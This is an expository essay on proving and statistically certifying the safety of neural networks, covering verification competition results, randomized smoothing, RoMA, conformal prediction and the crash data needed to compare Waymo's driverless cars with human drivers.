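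The researchers wrote ten properties. One requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. A proof covers every encounter in those ranges, which flight testing cannot do.

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of 186 queries, made up of four properties checked on all 45 networks and six checked on one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. Each refutation includes a specific encounter in which the network violates the property, so engineers can replay it and fix the fault.

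Katz and colleagues also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete. All known methods for solving NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this. Levy and Perl conclude that exact methods are intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That may be right for hard queries, but the competition shows that exact methods can answer easy queries about larger networks.

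### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The 2026 competition compared 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results on five of the benchmarks show that progress is uneven.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Queries |
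|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice obeys a rule over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to chosen pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
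| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives a change of up to 1–15 units in every pixel | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a linear formula | 15 minutes on average | 59 | 1 | 60 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Its 18 properties allowed changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Such proofs are feasible because their difficulty depends less on the number of neurons than on how many can switch between on and off within X, and most can't if the permitted change is tiny.

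The vision transformers were more than 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 queries unresolved. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, use an attention mechanism that multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are loose. The benchmark's designers had already simplified these networks to two or three layers, and the networks label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. But the designers had also discarded the images that were easy to verify, so the tool would have succeeded more often than 123 times in 200 on ordinary images.

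No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. The winning tool found counterexamples for 36 of them, even though two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95% of German road signs in ordinary tests. A better solver could not have proved those 36 properties, because they are false.

The verifier can also be wrong. A tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 queries in a transformer benchmark. That benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers had removed images with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require proofs that a separate program could check, and a certifier should probably ask for them too.

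Rounding makes matters worse, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas the processor in a car rounds every result. On the adaptive cruise control benchmark, the winner proved 34 of 50 properties, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was both proved and refuted. This was probably a borderline case, because under the rules a counterexample that misses by no more than 0.0001 earns credit but does not overturn a proof. Engineers can guard against this by making the limit in the proof slightly stricter than the real one.

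### From small transformers to driving models

Recent attempts to prove properties of language models cover only parts of a network or narrow properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds on the attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The first-layer results cover five text samples and 480 queries, at about a second per sample. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) consider variations in a sentence's wording and bound the gap between GPT-2's internal signals and the output of a simpler network used to interpret them. They acknowledge that such verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so their proofs treat each layer separately.

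In the same study, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, but a vision-language-action model takes instructions in words, and if a synonym can change its output, nobody can prove that it ignores such rewording.

The number of possible instructions can make proof infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can run a language model but not look inside it may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. Proof becomes feasible only if a compact rule describes the permitted inputs. A carmaker could meet this condition for navigation commands by allowing only a short fixed menu, but it can't restrict what the cameras see in the same way.

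*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies image encoders such as CLIP, which vision-language models use to turn a picture into a vector. It guarantees that the vector stays similar to the original when the pixels change by a limited amount. The guarantee comes from smoothing, which averages the encoder's output over noisy copies of the image, so it is a statistical certificate rather than a proof about the network as built.

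Alpamayo 1, with 10 billion parameters, is about 70 times the size of VGGNet16. It is about 130,000 times the size of the vision transformers in the competition, which are a fairer comparison because driving models of this type are built from transformers. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill 20 of the 24 gigabytes on the graphics card that the winning verifier used, before the verifier stored any bounds. Distillation helps, but a student network a hundred times smaller would still be over 1,000 times larger than the competition's transformers.

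The decoder adds a difficulty that an image classifier does not have. Alpamayo-R1 turns random noise into a path in five steps, so a verifier would have to pass its bounds through the decoder five times, and the bounds would loosen each time. Gaussian noise also has no upper limit, so unless the developer uses a fixed noise value, a proof could cover only the more likely values.

### Describing a pedestrian in pixels

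Even if a future solver could handle a network of any size within a second, an engineer would still have to define X and Y. This was straightforward for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and "directly ahead and approaching" is a range for each. It is harder for a driving model, whose input is millions of brightness values.

For the rule "brake if a pedestrian is about to step out", X would have to contain every image of such a pedestrian, in any clothing and weather, partly hidden by any parked car, and exclude images of people who are just standing at the kerb. As with images of an oncoming car, no formula defines that set. A second neural network could sort the images, but then the proof would depend on that network, and nobody has proved that it recognises pedestrians. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems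 with Foundation Models*, make the general point that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move over time, rather than pixels.

The cystic duct is harder still to specify, because it is defined by what it connects to rather than by how it looks. When inflammation hides the point where it joins the bile duct, two patients' endoscope images could look almost identical even though the exposed tube is the cystic duct in one and the common bile duct in the other. No rule about the pixels could then be correct for both patients. The right specification would require the model to stop and request a better view, but "the view is inadequate" is no easier to write as a formula.

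One partial solution is to verify the network together with an image generator. In the competition's taxiing benchmark, the controller steers an aircraft using camera pictures. The benchmark's designers attached a network that generates these pictures from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values for variations in the surroundings. The input set X is then a range for each number, and verifiers settled all 60 queries. Another benchmark uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, in images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The competition's winner proved eight of that benchmark's 21 properties and refuted 12.

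These proofs cover every picture the generator can produce within the stated ranges. If the generator never produces a wet windscreen or an overturned lorry, the proofs do not apply to those scenes. Engineers have to test how closely the generated pictures match real ones.

Engineers can also start the proof after perception. Waymo's system extracts explicit objects, so they can write rules about those objects' positions and speeds. But if the perception network misses a cyclist, she is not among those objects, and the planner can hit her while still satisfying the rule it was proven to follow.

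### Why robustness to pixel changes is not safety

Robustness proofs start from one image that a person has labelled, so they do not need a description of what a pedestrian is. This is why they are so common in image benchmarks, but they are easy to overinterpret.

The sets they cover are extremely small. A change of 1/255 is one level of brightness. If a pedestrian takes one step forward, the pixels along the edge of her coat can change by a hundred levels or more. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, includes camera movement, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 properties. But a typical movement was a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 30 miles an hour travels in under a microsecond.

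A car also cannot obtain a proof for each new scene as it drives. At ten images a second and up to 100 seconds per query, verifying one second of driving could take more than a quarter of an hour. The proofs therefore have to cover recorded images. A developer can report the share of those images for which a proof succeeded, but extending that figure to future driving is a statistical inference from a sample.

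Even a correct and robust label does not determine what the car does. The network may recognise a pedestrian under every small change to the image and still brake too late. Proving a property of the car's path would be closer to proving safety, but whether a path through a gap in traffic is safe depends on what the oncoming driver does next.

Robustness can also conflict with safe driving. In the one-pixel attack on the traffic light, a person can still see that the light is red, so the network should ignore the change. But a real traffic light far down the road may occupy only a few pixels, and a network that ignored every change to a few pixels would not notice when the light turned red. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* similarly argues that limits on how quickly a language model's output may change with its input prevent the sharp switching that some computations need.

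Robustness proofs rule out one kind of fault, sensitivity to sensor noise or tampering that slightly alters the tested images. When a proof fails, it often produces an image to investigate. In a safety case, these proofs could support a claim about camera noise, but not a claim about collisions.

### Putting the vehicle in the loop

A collision results from a sequence of decisions, each of which changes what the car sees next. Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with the equations of motion. The verifier starts from a set S₀ of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds, works out every action that the network could choose, and computes every state that the car could then reach:

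S₁ contains g(s, f(s)) for every s in S₀,

where f is the network and g gives the vehicle's next state. The verifier repeats this for S₂, S₃ and so on. If none of the sets includes a collision, the car is safe up to that time, provided that the equations are right.

The bounds now loosen with every time step as well as with every layer. Suppose a car starts up to 1 metre to either side of the lane centre, and its controller halves the offset at each step. After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. But interval arithmetic treats the offset (up to 1 metre) and the correction (up to half a metre) as independent, so it allows for a correction in the wrong direction and gives an offset of up to 1.5 metres after one step. After ten steps the bound is about 58 metres. Practical tools such as CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, therefore use more elaborate shapes that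 track how the quantities depend on one another, which takes more computation.

Engineers can avoid following the car step by step if they find a set of safe states where, from any state in the set, the network's action leads to another state in the set. One proof then covers all future time. The competition's cersyve benchmark tests this on simple control tasks, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and states described by two to six numbers. The winner proved six of the 12 queries and refuted the other six. A related benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone that moves in two dimensions, where the winner proved 68 of 80 properties and refuted the rest. To suit the verifiers, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the original equations.

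Those state descriptions are far smaller than a camera image, and closed-loop proofs that include a camera need a generator with the limits already described. They also need a trustworthy model of the physical world. Carmakers' equations for braking are good on dry asphalt but less good on wet leaves. For the clip applier, the equations would have to describe how inflamed tissue stretches and tears, which differs from patient to patient.

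Other road users are the hardest part to model. If the proof assumes that an oncoming driver might do anything physically possible, including swerving into the waiting car, no unprotected turn is provably safe and the car can never leave the junction. The engineer has to assume limits, such as that oncoming cars stay in their lane and accelerate no faster than a stated rate. The proof then holds only while other drivers stay within those limits, and traffic data are needed to estimate how often they don't.

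## Statistical certificates for networks too large to prove

A driving model too large for any verifier can still run several times a second in a car, and statistical certificates depend on that speed. An engineer runs the network on a large sample of inputs and infers a bound on how often it fails, valid at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. A bigger network takes longer to run, but the mathematics stays the same, and the engineer does not need access to the weights. The bound's usefulness depends on where the sample came from: noise added to one image, small disturbances of many images, or past cases with known answers.

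### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's answer with a majority vote. The engineer adds random noise to every pixel of an image x, many times over, runs the network f on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer:

g(x) = the answer c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot shift far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the limit. If the winning answer has a share p_A of the votes, a change of total size d can reduce that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) but no lower, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner keeps its majority while this exceeds one half, so the safe radius is

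R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose a network classifies a traffic light as red in 990 of 1,000 noisy copies, with σ set to 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 97.6%, which makes R about 1. A change of that size could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the network, which may even be random, so it covers decoders that start from noise, like Alpamayo's, which are awkward for verifiers. But a vote needs a limited set of answers, and two noisy copies will almost never produce exactly the same path. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by first sorting the outputs into classes, which are either a robot's fixed commands or groups of sentences that a second language model classifies as equivalent. For the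 unprotected turn, the classes might be "yield" and "go".

Their proof allows the sorter to make mistakes, as long as it errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. A sorter can easily violate the second condition. If the model answers "yield" on 45% of noisy copies, and the sorter misreads a fifth of the "go" answers as "yield" but never the reverse, then "yield" wins the vote with 56%, and the certificate is for an answer that the model gives less than half the time.

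Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each photograph, using 100,000 noisy copies. Seferis and colleagues certified a vision-language model's refusals of harmful requests on four data-centre graphics processors. Reducing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 cut the time from 38 seconds to 2.8, but shrank the certified radius to about 60% of its size. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 38 metres in 2.8 seconds.

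A developer could compute the certificate for the smoothed network in the laboratory and let the car run the plain network, but the certificate would not apply to the plain network. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, a 2026 study of route planning for groups of robots, shows why a developer might be tempted to do this. Smoothing reduced success without any attack to about 65% for every policy tested, and the researchers deployed the unsmoothed policy and kept the certificate as a sanity check.

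The radii are small compared with ordinary changes in a street scene. If a pedestrian's step changes 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each, the total change is √1000 × 100/255, or about 12. The largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues list results on full-size photographs is 3, and at that radius the smoothed network had a correct, certified label for only 12% of images. The vote can also be stable and wrong, because the calculation doesn't check whether the light is red.

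### RoMA and gRoMA

Smoothing gives a guarantee against the worst change within the radius. A certifier may care more about how often ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise or a scratched lens, cause a failure. RoMA, the method behind Levy and Perl's certification proposal, estimates that rate. Counting failures would take too many samples if they are rare, so RoMA measures how close each sample came to causing one.

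Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, start from one correctly labelled image and generate, say, 1,000 copies with every pixel altered at random by up to ε. For each copy they record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. They then run a statistical test (Anderson–Darling) to see whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, a Box–Cox transformation, (s^λ − 1)/λ, stretches or compresses the scale of the scores s, and the researchers test again. If the second test fails as well, RoMA returns no result. Otherwise the mean μ and standard deviation τ of the scores give the chance that a wrong label reaches a chosen confidence c:

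P(failure) = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/τ).

In one of their examples, μ is 0.499, τ is 0.059 and c is 0.6. The threshold is 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4.3% of disturbances should cause a confident error. (Levy and Katz print 4.1%, which corresponds to a τ of 0.058.)

The method requires normally distributed scores, but fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave them before the transformation. After the transformation, RoMA completed 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. The remaining images are left out of any average, and nobody knows whether the network is least reliable on them.

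*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The comparison used five networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes and estimated violation rates of 0.8% to 2.8%, while Exact Count had not finished on any of the five after 24 hours. Levy and Perl cite this comparison as evidence that RoMA is accurate to within 1% on networks such as ACAS Xu in under 16 minutes, but the original results support a weaker claim, because there was no exact figure to check RoMA's estimates against.

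The 1% agreement comes from six small synthetic networks, which violated their rule on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. On the most reliable of the six, RoMA estimated 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%, making the network look safer than it was. An error of one percentage point is tolerable at these rates but far too large for checking whether a failure rate is below one in a million.

### From a fitted curve to a rare event

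If the fitted curve puts the threshold six standard deviations above the mean, the calculated failure rate is 10⁻⁹. The highest of 1,000 scores will typically be a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the data stop about halfway to the threshold. The estimate is fragile even if the scores are normal. Raising the fitted standard deviation τ from 0.058 to 0.059 nearly doubles the calculated failure rate, and an estimate of τ from 1,000 scores is typically off by at least 0.001.

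The larger risk is that the true curve has a different shape where there are no data. If a network's scores were normally distributed for all but one in 10,000 disturbances, and on that one it abruptly failed to detect the pedestrian, a sample of 1,000 would miss the fault about 90% of the time. The scores would then probably pass the test, and RoMA would report a rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate was 100,000 times higher. The one-pixel attack on a traffic light that Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce from earlier work suggests that abrupt failures are a real possibility. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault and so certify an unsafe system.

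Language models present further problems. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on 1,821 sentences that it had to classify as positive or negative. When they replaced words with near-synonyms, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after transformation. The method still estimated robustness at 94.44% from a sample of 500 sentences, close to the 94.61% they found by trying every single-character error. But they could check this only because the possible errors were few enough to list, and a failure rate near 5% is again far from the rare failures in the tail.

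When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either exhaustive testing or narrowing ε, the permitted range of disturbances, until the scores are normal, with a warning that the rest is uncertified. Exhaustive testing is impossible for camera images. Narrowing ε conflicts with their own rule that an authority should fix it before the test, because the final range would then depend on where the scores are normal. The narrower range could also exclude disturbances, such as glare, that remain just as common in use.

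### Averaging over images, and what Hoeffding's inequality costs

RoMA's result applies to one image. gRoMA, its extension, repeats the calculation for many images of a category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²), so n = ln(2/α) / (2t²) at confidence 1 − α.

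Because t is squared, a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples. The table assumes 95% confidence.

| Margin of error | Samples needed | Time at 1,000 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | under a second |
| 0.01 | 18,444 | 18 seconds |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 31 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 58 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 58 million years |

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more cases than necessary here because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Direct counting could support a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁶ with about three million independent cases and no failures, though this would still require photographing many different pedestrians.

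In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested their method on an image classifier with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per category, and reported robustness between 99.52% and 99.91%. They accepted a margin of five percentage points, at least ten times the failure rates they measured. They calculated the probability of exceeding that margin as below 0.16%, but assumed that local scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that the values cannot cross. The only certain limits are 0 and 1, and with these the formula gives an upper bound above 1 on that probability for 100 images, which provides no guarantee.

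More images would not correct a badly fitted tail either. The inequality bounds the gap between the average of RoMA's estimates over the sample and their average over all images. If the estimates are wrong for each image, both averages are wrong too.

gRoMA also skips every image that the network misclassifies before perturbation, so the 6.3% of ordinary test images that the classifier in the experiment got wrong did not lower its robustness score. Levy and Perl do the same in their emergency-brake case study. The developer samples correctly classified pictures of pedestrians, applies RoMA to each, and passes the brake if the Hoeffding bound is no higher than 10⁻⁹, so a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect even without perturbation would not count against the brake.

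The case study describes a test design but reports no network, sample or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the required sample in advance for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they leave out the calculation. The result is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images, or more than 300 million for every person alive.

### Disturbances outside the certified range

Both methods discussed so far start from a mathematical description of what might go wrong with an image. Recent tests of robot models suggest that such descriptions leave out a lot. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models while changing what they saw, the instructions they received and how the robot carried out their commands. The models completed 79–97% of tasks under clean conditions and 40–63% under the altered ones. Adding a distracting object left on average 78% of the original success rate. Delaying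 the robot's actions, which no certificate about pixels covers, was among the worst changes and left 48%.

Results from clean trials were a poor guide to which model would perform well in altered ones. Two of the models, AVA-VLA and CogACT, succeeded in 95% and 94% of clean trials but in 50% and 58% of altered ones.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared matched pairs of simulated household tasks, 80 for each condition, using the robot model GR00T N1.5. The model succeeded in 59 of the 80 clean runs, 44 at the middle of three levels of camera rotation, and 48 at the highest. The difference between 44 and 48 could be chance, but it is a reason not to test only the highest level and assume that milder ones are safer. At the highest level of lighting change, the total barely moved, to 57 successes, even though 18 of the 80 outcomes differed from the clean runs, ten changing from success to failure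 and eight from failure to success. A similar average can therefore hide changes in which tasks the model fails.

These were simulated manipulation tasks, so the size of the drop does not carry over to cars or operating theatres.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses real cases with known answers instead of a description of disturbances. It provides a systematic way to express uncertainty in the network's outputs rather than a bound on its failure rate.

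Take the clip decision, and suppose a model has to say whether the exposed tube is the cystic duct, the cystic artery or the common bile duct. Surgeons label one image from each of 1,000 past operations. For each image, the engineer computes a score, 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label, so that a high score means the model did badly. The engineer sorts the scores and takes as threshold q the one in position

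k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is now the permitted error rate. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, this is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so q is the 991st smallest score. For a new patient, the model outputs every label that would score no more than q:

C(x) = {y : 1 − confidence(y | x) ≤ q}.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. If the model gives the cystic duct 0.97, the set contains only that label, and the robot may go ahead. If it gives the cystic duct 0.80 and the bile duct 0.17, the set contains both, and the robot stops and either asks the surgeon or moves the camera for a better view.

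The set contains the correct label with probability at least 99%, however bad the model is. The scores need not be normally distributed. If the new case comes from the same source as the 1,000 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, and 991 of those places are at or below q. A poor model produces larger sets, which trigger more requests for help.

The 99% guarantee applies to all cases together, including those in which the robot asks for help. If 80% of cases give a single label and all the errors fall among them, 1.25% of the robot's unaided decisions are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. With 1,000 calibration cases and the 991st score as the threshold, nearly half of possible samples give a true error rate above 1%. An authority that wants an error rate of at most 1% with 95%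 confidence, as in the formula for modest assurance, should require the 996th score instead, which makes the robot ask for help more often.

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, applied the idea to a ground robot and to simulated driving. Their system separates uncertainty about what it sees from uncertainty about its plan. It calibrates the vision encoder's confidence about which objects are present, and looks again if that confidence is too low. It also translates the model's written plan into a small state machine, checks it against formal specifications such as traffic rules, and uses the results to calibrate the model's confidence that its plan complies. Together with retraining on cases of low uncertainty, this reduced the variability of the model's outputs by up to 40% and raised the probability of meeting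 the specifications by up to 5%. These gains are useful, but neither figure measures the rate of collisions.

Bhatt and colleagues claim more for their perception score than the standard guarantee supports. They describe the score as a lower bound on the chance of correctly identifying the objects in a particular image. After seeing the image, they choose the threshold that leaves exactly one label in the set and read off the matching error rate. The standard guarantee holds only on average over images, and only for an error rate chosen beforehand. The score may still be a sensible trigger for a second look.

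### When the average moves

Suppose that a tenth of the patients in the calibration sample have inflamed gallbladders, and that the prediction set misses the correct label for 5.5% of them and 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is the promised 1% (0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5%). But the rate for patients with inflamed gallbladders is more than five times that, and mistakes were already most likely for them.

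If the robot moves to a hospital that takes emergencies, where half the gallbladders are inflamed, the error rate with the same model and threshold is 0.5 × 5.5% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 3%. The ranking argument does not apply because the new patients do not come from the same source as the old ones. Calibrating separately for inflamed and healthy gallbladders would solve this problem, but a different endoscope or an unfamiliar surgical technique would still require labelled cases from the new hospital.

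Video also breaks the assumption because each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. At ten frames a second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds of one drive. An engineer who calibrates on 100 frames from each of ten operations has closer to ten independent cases than to 1,000. The errors cluster as well. One per cent of the frames in an hour's drive is 360 frames, which could be 36 unbroken seconds of failing to detect the same motorcycle. The model's decisions also determine what the camera records next, so a new driving policy changes the distribution the images come from.

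Engineers can treat a whole drive or operation as one case and score it by its worst moment. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) does this for a robot arm. It scores each complete run by the largest change in any commanded movement when researchers shift the camera by at most one degree and one millimetre in each direction, so the score again covers only a bounded disturbance. The score also leaves out the gripper, which the researchers record separately, although closing the jaws is the most important command on a clip applier.

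Scoring whole operations gives a guarantee per operation, which is what patients care about. A 1% error rate at each of 17 steps could add up to 17% per operation, whereas a 1% rate for the worst step applies to the whole operation. This approach requires data from more operations, because each one supplies a single score instead of thousands. By the formula for k, a 1% error rate requires at least 99 complete operations, and a 0.3% rate requires at least 333. With fewer, k is larger than the number of scores, so the set has to include every label and the robot asks for help every time.

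## How much driving or surgery a claimed failure rate needs

A developer can also run the complete system on the road or in the operating theatre and count how often it causes harm. This tests the sensors, controller and fallback together with the network under real conditions, and it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But serious harm is rare, so a system can run for a long time without causing any and still be more dangerous than a human driver or surgeon.

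### What a clean record proves

Call each mile, turn or operation a trial, and let p be the chance that a trial ends in harm. If the trials are independent, a system with rate p gets through n of them cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim at 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a developer needs enough clean trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

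The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A record with no harms therefore supports the claim only if a system with a failure rate of exactly p would cause about three harms on average over the same number of trials. The required number of trials rises to 4.7/p if one harm occurs and 6.3/p if two occur.

The formula assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same throughout the trials, and that the developer fixes the number of trials beforehand. If a company restarted its count after every crash, even a dangerous car would eventually complete the required number of trials without one.

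### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied this formula to driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles:

n ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

At the 2026 rate of 1.02, the required distance is 294 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But a regulator who wants the evidence before allowing 10,000 cars onto the road can't use those cars to collect it.

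The 275 million miles would show only that the car is no worse than people. Showing that it is better by a given margin takes far more:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
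| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires about 96 deaths to have happened, because a count that small already has a margin of error of 20%. The third row uses the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where H is the human rate and λ is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. Without that second term the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but a safer car would then fail the test half the time. The difference H − λ is squared, so small improvements are very expensive to demonstrate. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

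Large improvements take much less driving to demonstrate. A car that killed 80% fewer people per mile would have a better than 80% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths.

Another way to reduce the mileage is to count something more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the RAND study, proposed counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. Using RAND's graph, Bishop put the required distance at about a million miles. The proposal works if an automated car's crashes are fatal as often as human drivers' crashes, which is hard to know in advance because the car may crash in different ways.

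### Waymo's record

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, just short of 275 million. They drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties, on surface streets only. Waymo counts their crashes from police reports and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that go unreported. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

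The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
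| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

For these outcomes, in these cities and on these streets, the data are enough to show that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver. The result for serious crashes would hold even against a much stricter benchmark. If drunk and reckless drivers caused half of the 58 and those were left out, Waymo's three would still be clearly fewer than the remaining 29. However, Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the police report by publication, and with a count as small as three, a few late reports could change the percentage noticeably.

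The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the type closest to the unprotected turn, compared with an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of its total. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and, to match police data, crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo's behaviour contributed.

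Much of this evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. Their latest peer-reviewed paper covers 56.7 million miles, and its largest reduction was also in intersection crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study that used insurance claims instead of police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Newer vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

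The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall, and 81% lower for injury crashes. But it was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles. Waymo's own page lists a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and severities, and Waymo's extra weight for busy districts probably raises the human benchmark there, but the large gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison.

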